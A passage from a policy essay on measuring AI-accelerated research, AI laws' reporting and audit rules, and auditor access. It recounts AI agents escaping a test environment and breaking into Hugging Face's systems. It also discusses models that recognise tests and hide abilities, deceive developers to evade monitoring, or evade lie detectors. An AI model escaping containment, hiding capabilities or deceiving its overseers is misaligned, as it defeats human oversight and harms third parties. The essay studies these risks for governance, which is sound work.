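The evidence is inconclusive. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI as its baseline. If Anthropic's pace varied within those months, its fastest rate would be higher than the average and so harder to double. But AI may already have been helping in 2025, which would make METR's baseline too high and its estimate of the acceleration too low.

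The policy also doesn't specify how certain the company must be. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would already have triggered a rule that applied whenever a developer couldn't rule out a doubling, but not one that required 95% confidence that a doubling had occurred. The bank regulators who designed the yellow zone faced this problem and put the burden of proof on the bank, but Anthropic's policy leaves the choice to Anthropic.

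### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

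A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements could be true. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be contributing a great deal while the index rises at its old rate. Anthropic excluded this situation from its threshold in July. The company's view could also have changed, or an executive in an interview may have chosen a more exciting description than the people who compiled the index. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the underlying data.

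On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI released a record of its base models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used this record to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

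OpenAI's sevenfold change in how fast loss falls isn't comparable to Anthropic's twofold change in how fast test scores rise, so the figures don't show that OpenAI is accelerating more. The data also don't show how much of the improvement came from AI, and OpenAI chose which record to publish and supplied the readings. But because OpenAI released the numbers, METR could do its own calculation without a confidentiality agreement, and anyone who disagrees with METR's method can try another. Anthropic gave METR much more information, but the public can check less of it.

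### The companies' case for measuring themselves

Companies have evidence that outsiders can't easily reproduce. The most direct outside measurement would be an experiment in which researchers or programmers do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR (2026) found that this had become harder to run by February because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who benefit most may be the least willing to give it up, so results from the remaining volunteers probably understate the effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thought AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but had only very weak evidence of how much.

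Interpreting internal data also requires knowledge of how the company works. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. An outsider who had only the data and couldn't interview staff would have found it even harder to interpret.

Another argument is that companies need the flexibility to change their tests. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests chosen in advance because its most accurate tests changed often and fixed ones could miss new risks or set off false alarms. A law that named one test in 2024 might now depend on a saturated one. But this flexibility also lets the company choose both the method and when to change it. Researchers have proposed standard metrics that would leave less of this choice to each company.

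Confidentiality is the most serious objection to publishing everything. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their own research. If a trigger is meant to slow a dangerous acceleration, publishing details that help competitors go faster could defeat its purpose.

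That is a good reason not to publish details of how to speed up research, but a weaker reason to withhold the same evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential, as the IAEA must with information about nuclear plants. It also doesn't explain why the public August report left out the company's view that it might already have exceeded a factor of 2, since competitors would have learned nothing from that about how to do it.

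Anthropic's record gives some support to self-assessment. The company admitted that its judgements were becoming subjective, recorded its doubts in the private report and showed that report to an evaluator who criticised it in public. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But these checks were largely voluntary, and a company less willing to hear criticism could have published the same sentence in August without inviting anyone to read the private report.

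Anthropic currently assesses itself, but its policy states that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. No such bodies exist yet, and Anthropic describes outside review of its reports as an experiment.

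## What AI laws require developers to measure, report and have audited

The four main laws on the most capable AI models, one European and three American, start to apply at a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. None uses the pace of AI research as a trigger. Training compute has an exact unit, unlike the pace of research, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

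The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets it at 10^26. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also set it at 10^26. Most duties in the American laws apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

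| Law | Numbers that activate it | Who computes them | Who can check | Maximum fine for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Developer | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test the model | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for most duties | Developer | No audits or inspections; the attorney general can sue | $1 million |
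| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Developer | As in California, but a new state office can add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Developer | An auditor hired by the developer each year from 2028; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Who has to tell the government

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include information showing that the model has reached or will reach the threshold. The developer can argue that the model should not be given the "systemic risk" label even though it meets the threshold. The Commission can also apply the label to a model that nobody has reported to it, according to ai-act-law.eu's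 *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

The American laws don't require any developer to file its compute figure. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, but the required contents are names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that decides its largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations files nothing, and so does a company that has never trained a model, so regulators can't tell the two apart from filings. American regulators have the same problem with laboratories that report no accidents. New York's office could reduce the problem because the law lets it add reporting requirements.

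Revenue is much easier for outsiders to check than compute, since accountants audit it for reasons unrelated to AI. New York originally used compute to decide which developers were large, but it switched to California's revenue test in an amendment that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. Compute still has to be measured, because a company must cross the compute threshold to be a frontier developer.

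### Estimating compute from outside

The developer has logs of every training run. An outsider has to estimate the total from its parts:

operations = chips × top speed per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Suppose an outsider correctly learns that a company trained a model for 100 days on 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they average less than their top speed. If they averaged 40% of it, the total would be 6.9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold, but at 60% it would be 1.04 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The outsider usually has to guess the number of chips and days as well.

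The American laws also count any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training in which the model tries tasks and gets scored) and other material changes toward the threshold. If the company in the example achieved 40% and then ran reinforcement learning for another 100 days on half the chips, the total would again be 1.04 × 10^26. Counting every stage stops a developer from staying below the threshold by splitting one large run into smaller ones. But outsiders may find the later stages even harder to observe than the first.

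The definition leaves developers some room to choose a favourable method. They often use an older model to write training material for a new one, and the laws don't specify whether the computing for that counts. A developer near the threshold could leave it out under a defensible reading of the statute.

Public estimates of training compute can also be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates have typically overstated the compute used to train Anthropic's models. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

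Anthropic is in a much better position to know the figure than the people estimating it. But it benefits from a low figure, as French employers did from a low headcount, and outsiders have no logs to confirm its correction. This isn't evidence that the company's figure is wrong, but it means a regulator must either take the company's word or rely on public estimates and risk pursuing a company that had no obligations under the law.

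If Kaplan counted compute as the statutes do, most of the 2026 Claude models are not "frontier models" under the American laws. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but it must issue a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model. California encourages, but does not require, it to report incidents involving other models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the European threshold but would not trigger these American duties.

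Training compute is becoming a less accurate indicator of the capabilities legislators wanted it to track, which is a more serious problem than measurement error. In an example from Anthropic's safety policy, better algorithms triple the effectiveness of each unit of compute every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Even if the developer reported compute accurately, the model could fall below a fixed threshold that was meant to cover it. The European law partly allows for this, since it can also cover a model because of its high-impact capabilities.

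From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The California Legislature told it to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". A definition based on compute is simple and can be applied before training, but is hard for other parties to verify. One based on the pace of AI research would do badly on all three criteria, which helps to explain why legislators haven't used it.

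### What Europe can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, test a model and require corrective measures.

Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must document the compute and energy used in training, keep the record for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. Having both figures is useful because chips use a roughly predictable amount of electricity to perform a given number of operations, so a developer that understated one figure would have to understate the other to match.

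Signatories must also give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of finalising them. They must give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safety restrictions, unless an equally safe model is already available. A company that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies with the law.

Companies that build products on a developer's model can also provide information. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel, open since July 2026, through which they can complain to the Commission about a developer they think has broken the rules. These companies may notice that a released model differs from its documentation, but they are unlikely to know how much compute went into it.

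### The second set of thresholds

Once a large developer comes under the American laws, a second trigger, which the developer sets itself, matters more than the first. The developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a serious crime or cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

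These laws make voluntary policies enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined. However, the developer still chooses the indicator, the value and the test. It can also change them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI research, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The risk of a fine therefore gives developers some reason to make vague promises.

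The European code leaves companies less choice. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models haven't reached, and add safety margins for capabilities their tests may have missed. They must also forecast when their models will pass the highest tier already reached. Companies still choose the measures, but they can't treat every uncertainty as a reason to stay in the lower tier.

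### Models used only inside the company

The models that speed up AI research the most may be ones the public can't use. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to others, so the developer doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use.

Some requirements also apply to internal use. A large developer's framework must cover it, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses any alternative schedule itself, while New York and Illinois must agree to it. An earlier version of the California bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The summaries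 are now confidential and exempt from public records laws.

A summary is weak evidence of whether a threshold has been met, because the state receives no test results and has no stated right to ask for the full assessment. A summary can also leave out doubts, as happened with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, where the private version contained doubts that the company's public sentence about the pace of research did not.

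European law is less clear on this point. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes a separate exemption for models built into systems for purely internal processes, and that exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. An unreleased model that does a company's AI research could plausibly fall under either rule, so a developer that wanted to avoid European duties would call it a research model.

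### False and misleading statements

The three American laws ban false or misleading statements in almost the same words. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

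Only large developers face the main fines, because the penalty clauses name only them. A company with $400 million in revenue that lies about a catastrophic risk breaks the law, but these clauses impose no fine on it. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

Lawmakers reduced the maximum penalties during negotiations. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York's two caps, originally $10 million and $30 million, also fell by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. New York and Illinois can add $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement.

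The European fines are much larger. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Commission can impose such a fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, or for refusing access to a model, if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Including incomplete information is important because a developer can report an accurate figure and leave out the evidence that it may be too low.

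An understated compute figure might not fall under the American bans, because a number of operations isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. If so, California would have to show that the true figure was above the threshold and then fine the company for failing to publish the required documents.

It is harder still to prove that an estimate was misleading. A developer might publish a central estimate just below its threshold without adding that it thinks the true value may well be above the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that the omission was misleading. The developer could reply that the estimate was honest, and that the pace of research is a different subject from catastrophic risk. A wider range of defensible estimates makes it easier to show that a low one was reasonable.

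One objection on the LessWrong page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that a company can avoid the risk of making a false statement by not talking about catastrophic risk. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, but it applies less to the reports that the law requires. The good-faith exemption also protects a company that speaks frankly and turns out to be wrong.

### The Hugging Face breach

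In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, acting autonomously, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 was already in force, but OpenAI did not have to report the breach under it because the law defines a "critical safety incident" too narrowly, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

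The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

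The Hugging Face breach looks like a loss of control, but that category requires a death or injury. The law lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one way a catastrophe can happen, but if nobody is hurt, the damage at stake must exceed $1 billion.

The fourth category is the closest match. Goyal and colleagues summarise it as covering behaviour outside an evaluation, but it excludes only tests designed to bring out this deception, so a model that deceived its developer during an ordinary test could still qualify. OpenAI, the company responsible for filing any report, would first have had to decide whether its agents had used deception and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

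New York and Illinois copied the definition. Their deadlines are 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but incidents outside the definition still don't have to be reported.

A narrow definition has some advantages. Developers test models to find dangerous behaviour, and a duty to report every escape from a test environment might discourage difficult tests or send the state too many trivial reports. The California bill's drafters narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm. But when agents leave a test and break into another company's systems, that is a serious near miss, the kind of event aviation regulators learn from before anyone dies. A separate, confidential category for near misses would have covered it. Few governments have one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found stable arrangements for reporting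 incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

Because OpenAI had no legal duty to report, it could negotiate the terms of the only outside investigation. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. It was limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

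Six days may be enough to answer seven questions if the company's records are good. The ban on querying the model limited the investigators more, because they couldn't test whether it would behave the same way again. Under the European law, the Commission could demand access to a covered model and fine a developer that refused, but California's law contains no such power.

In one experiment, the same researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and built a detector to judge whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different query. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive for catching the substitution, while extra data and computing power mattered more for a standard test of fairness. These were simple simulated models, so the result may not carry over to large commercial ones. But it suggests that an auditor who sees only the answers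 a company hands over would have difficulty noticing manipulated ones.

### The Illinois audits

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. It must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to read material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

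The report must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any significant departure from the law's requirements, and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

These rules would forbid openly buying a result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The rules don't assign auditors at random, require a second measurement to check the first, or limit how long one firm can keep the same client. An auditor who reports serious problems can expect to lose next year's contract.

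The audit is also limited to compliance with the law, which mostly means whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the developer's measurements. If the framework lets senior executives judge whether a threshold has been crossed, and they did so in the way the developer promised, the developer can pass.

The state also doesn't get to see everything the auditor saw, because the developer may redact the report even when the state asks for it. Legislators considered that the state might hold an unredacted copy, since the law exempts such copies from public records requests, but they didn't entitle the state to one.

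### The argument over federal rules

Congress could replace much of this with a national system. The bills before it include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In October 2026, Reuters described a dispute over publishing audit results.

The argument for publishing audit findings is that outsiders need them to compare companies, and that auditors whose work is public have a reputation to protect. The argument against is that a detailed report could reveal security weaknesses or research methods, and that companies might tell auditors less if they expected it to be published. Illinois chose publication with redactions, which lets the developer decide first what counts as secret.

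The two positions can be reconciled. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, critiques a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 and suggests filing a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and having someone adjudicate disputed redactions. The public would still see less than the regulator, but the company would not decide alone what to withhold.

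OpenAI's proposal would build on the three state laws and then override them. It would require yearly independent audits and a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. CAISI would also develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI argues that the most important risks are national, and that democratic governments rather than individual companies should decide how fast AI advances. One national system would also spare developers from following several sets of definitions and deadlines.

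Khan mainly criticizes the proposal for depending on things that don't yet exist, including certified assessors and agreed metrics for recursive self-improvement. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something nobody can define can't bind anyone. If Congress overrode the state laws first and then waited for the metrics, the country could go years with neither system working. CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it measured, and it couldn't block a release.

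Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, was more optimistic about the auditors. In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, he points to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms, and considers both capable of doing the audits.

Didech is probably right about audits of procedure. An accounting firm with some technical staff can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and what the company left out of its public report. Khan is right about the pace of research. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its estimates of the acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its chosen method, but could not certify that the true figure was below two, because there is no agreed metric.

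## Independent monitoring and audit rights for indicators of AI-accelerated science

The pace of research has no agreed measure, but a rule could use narrower indicators of AI-accelerated science, such as the computing power that AI agents use for experiments. How well an outsider can check an indicator depends mostly on who holds the raw data.

| Indicator | Who holds the raw data | How an outsider could check it |
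|---|---|---|
| Share of research work done by AI | Developer | Classify a random sample of tasks again, using logs and interviews |
| Compute by activity | Developer, and sometimes a cloud provider | Compare the logged total with chip counts and electricity use, then examine a sample of jobs |
| Researchers' use of time | Developer | Have an outside firm collect the data |
| Length of task that AI can complete | Testers who can use the model | Repeat the tests |
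| Effect of AI on laboratory work | Whoever runs the trial | Analyse the data again or repeat the trial |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | DNA manufacturers | Compare orders with invoices and shipments |
| Experiments run by automated laboratories | Laboratory operators | Compare instrument logs with supplies used |
| Papers, solved problems and software flaws | Public databases | Count again |

### Records inside the developer

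*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and how well people still oversee it. Five come from experiments, such as AI's scores on research tasks and the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. Two come from staff surveys. The other seven use a company's own records of, for example, how researchers spend their time, where compute goes, and what AI systems may do without a person's approval.

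The metrics that companies would share most readily tend to be weaker evidence. A staff survey is cheap and reveals little to competitors, but researchers may misjudge how much AI helps them. Compute logs are better evidence, and companies already keep them to plan and control costs. But rivals could learn from them how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it, which is a good reason to let auditors see the logs in confidence. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could collect some metrics confidentially and combine them into industry-wide totals. These totals might help legislators but couldn't trigger an obligation for any one company.

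The share of research done by AI depends heavily on the definition. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, explain that Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 covers work that Claude mostly completed from a high-level request, while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. The share rises above 90% if it includes all work on which Claude at least "collaborates". A rule with a threshold of 50% would have to specify which definition it uses.

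Small errors also matter more as the share rises. If AI does its part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share done by AI)

At a share of 50%, the speed-up is 2, and an error of two percentage points in the share changes it to 1.9 or 2.1. At 95%, the speed-up is 20, and the same error changes it to 14 or 33. Real research has other bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues warn that one remaining task that needs people could hold back the whole process, and that automating it might greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. A threshold is easier to enforce if a company will cross it while the share is still moderate.

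Compute's share of research spending is one of the simplest metrics for an accountant to check. But if a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else, a 20% fall in the price of compute lowers the share from 75% to about 71% without changing who does the work.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish several measures of automation, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has proposed values that would trigger limits. Some researchers doubt that anyone could choose such values well. In a survey the paper cites, one participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real risk. Using several indicators would reduce this problem, because a company would find it harder to keep them all low while its research accelerated.

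### Tests that outsiders can run

METR's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

A rule based on the time horizon would need frequent tests. Suppose the best model's horizon is 20 hours and doubles every four months. It would reach 40 hours, a full working week, after four months and 160 hours after a year, so a yearly audit like the one Illinois requires could detect that it had passed 40 hours eight months late.

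Outsiders can repeat these tests on public models, but they need the developer's permission to test the unreleased ones that its researchers use. The tasks are also tidier than real research, which has vaguer goals and slower feedback. A longer horizon shows that a model could do more of the work, but not how much faster a laboratory makes discoveries.

A controlled trial measures AI's effect on people's work more directly. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The models were more than half a year old when the results came out, and the trial didn't test whether AI speeds up experienced biologists. Trials are too slow to serve as triggers, but they could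 show whether a faster test, such as the time horizon, predicts effects in the laboratory.

### Records held by suppliers

Biologists buy much of their synthetic DNA from specialised manufacturers. If AI helps them design more proteins or genes, they will probably order more DNA to test the designs. The manufacturers aren't subject to the AI developers' thresholds, so they have less reason to understate total orders. But orders also rise when DNA gets cheaper, and a laboratory with its own DNA printer may not order any. An invoice doesn't show whether AI designed the sequence, so an auditor would have to ask a random sample of customers.

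Automated laboratories, where robots run experiments that customers submit as software instructions, can log whether a person or an AI agent sent each request. An auditor could check the logs against the chemicals and plastic plates the laboratory used. The number of experiments might rise just because AI agents submit many useless ones, so the indicator would also need a measure of results, such as the share of findings that another laboratory can reproduce.

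### Public counts

Anyone can check a public count, but the count may change because the rules for what it includes change. Suppose a website where researchers post papers limits each person to two submissions a month because AI has made papers so easy to write. The total might fall even if researchers did as much work as before, or it might keep rising because authors asked colleagues to submit papers for them. A trigger based on monthly submissions would therefore depend on the website's moderation policy as well as the amount of research.

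Reporting effort affects counts of software flaws in a similar way. The number recorded has risen for years, but it depends on how many flaws exist, what share people and AI tools find, and what share of those they record. AI can create more flaws by writing more code, and it can find a larger share of them by searching code. The recorded total doesn't separate these effects.

An indicator's value also depends on what it counts. Suppose an AI company reports 5,000 software flaws to the maintainers, and they fix 200. An indicator that counts reports would be 25 times as high as one that counts fixes.

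Counts of solved mathematical problems are harder to inflate, because others can check each proof and each problem counts only once. But a fixed list can run out. If people and AI systems solved 30 problems every six months, a list of 100 would last less than two years. A regulator can use public counts to decide where to look more closely, but they are a poor basis for imposing costly obligations.

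### What an auditor needs

To confirm an indicator inside a company, an auditor needs the raw logs and must choose which entries to examine, because the company could leave out inconvenient ones. The auditor also needs the unreleased models, because those are accelerating the company's research, and enough compute to repeat the company's tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that a secure test environment should keep the company from watching the auditor's tests, so that it can't prepare its models for them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper recommends that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

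Interviews help establish what a log entry means, for example whether the person who approved an experiment had read the proposal. They become less useful if staff no longer understand what the AI is doing. Bodkin and colleagues found that large open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They propose "comprehension audits", in which an outside auditor selects a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Such an audit could show that research is moving faster than staff can understand it, though it doesn't measure the pace itself.

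Evaluators' freedom to publish has been the hardest condition to agree on. On 13 October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirmed that METR's employee-level access had begun. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it or offer less next time.

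### How much access is enough

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how far more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access to a model. They trained small neural networks as auditors for each of three audit tasks. They varied how much of the model's internal activity each auditor could access, how many queries or responses it could examine, and how large it was.

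On two of the tasks, the auditor's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

| Task | Models audited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average | 1,650 small classifiers | With a large enough auditing network, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. |
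| Detect when a developer substitutes the model's answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | The auditor scored 0.5 from the answers alone, however much data it had, and about 0.7 on average with full access. |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. |

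A company and an auditor could use such results to negotiate. If the audit concerns average behaviour, the company might offer many more queries instead of internal access, but this would not work for detecting substituted answers.

With the most data and full access, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. More training data often made them slightly worse on new kinds, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the old one. Auditors won't know in advance how a model might deceive them, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure.

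### When a model recognises the test

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. A model that hides an ability during a test produces the same results as one that lacks it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it has no hidden objective.

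Repeating a test may not solve this. Suppose a test reveals an ability 90% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, and never if it does. If the model has an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, the chance that ten tests all miss the ability is 0.55^10, or about 0.3%. But if all ten share a feature that identifies them as tests, and there is a 50% chance that the model has learned to recognise that feature, the chance that all ten miss the ability is about 50%. Similarly, more tests on the standard emissions cycle failed to expose Volkswagen's software because the software recognised the cycle.

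Auditors can look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The results on unfamiliar lies suggest that such detectors may do worse in practice. The detectors also require access that outside evaluators usually lacked in 2024 and 2025, the period the paper uses to judge what evaluators can verify.

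A model's ability to recognise tests is less of a problem for indicators based on real work, because a model that deliberately does poor research all the time isn't accelerating research. If a model fails coding tests but writes most of the company's working code, the auditor knows the tests are unreliable, whether or not the model recognised them.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors' access limits how reliable their conclusions can be, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to indicate how far readers can trust a result. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

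| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and some internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Some internal access to the main systems, samples of logs, compute records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
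| 3, high | Several years | All models, detailed compute records, any process or relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

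Level 1 cannot confirm that a developer is below a threshold, because the auditor largely accepts what the company says. Level 2 is a reasonable minimum if the developer is careless or optimistic, but not if it is determined to deceive. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic used interviews and internal data, as level 2 does, but lacked direct testing of unreleased models. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from a larger market for audits. Still, the contributors are unusually frank about what each level can miss.

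### From a log entry to a confirmed trigger

An audit could turn raw records into a decision. Suppose a developer's obligations begin when more than 50% of its research compute in a quarter goes to experiments that AI agents chose and launched. The developer reports 44%.

The raw record is the log of jobs on the developer's computers. It lists each experiment, the number of chips it used, how long it ran and who or what started it. The auditor first checks that the log is complete. Electricity and chip records indicate that research used 200 million chip-hours, but the log accounts for only 190 million. Under a rule like the one for missing data from American power plants, the unexplained 5% counts as launched by AI.

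The auditor then picks 400 chip-hours at random from the log and looks up the experiment each belongs to. Sampling by hour gives larger experiments more weight. For each experiment, the auditor reads the AI agent's records and asks the responsible employee whether a person or an AI agent chose it. AI agents had chosen the experiments for 212 of the 400 hours, or 53%. The developer had labelled only 44% that way, because it credited people with experiments they had approved without reading.

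A second auditor classifies 80 of the 400 hours again without seeing the first auditor's answers, much as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. If the two often disagree, the definition is too vague to support a legal obligation. If they agree, the estimate for all research compute is

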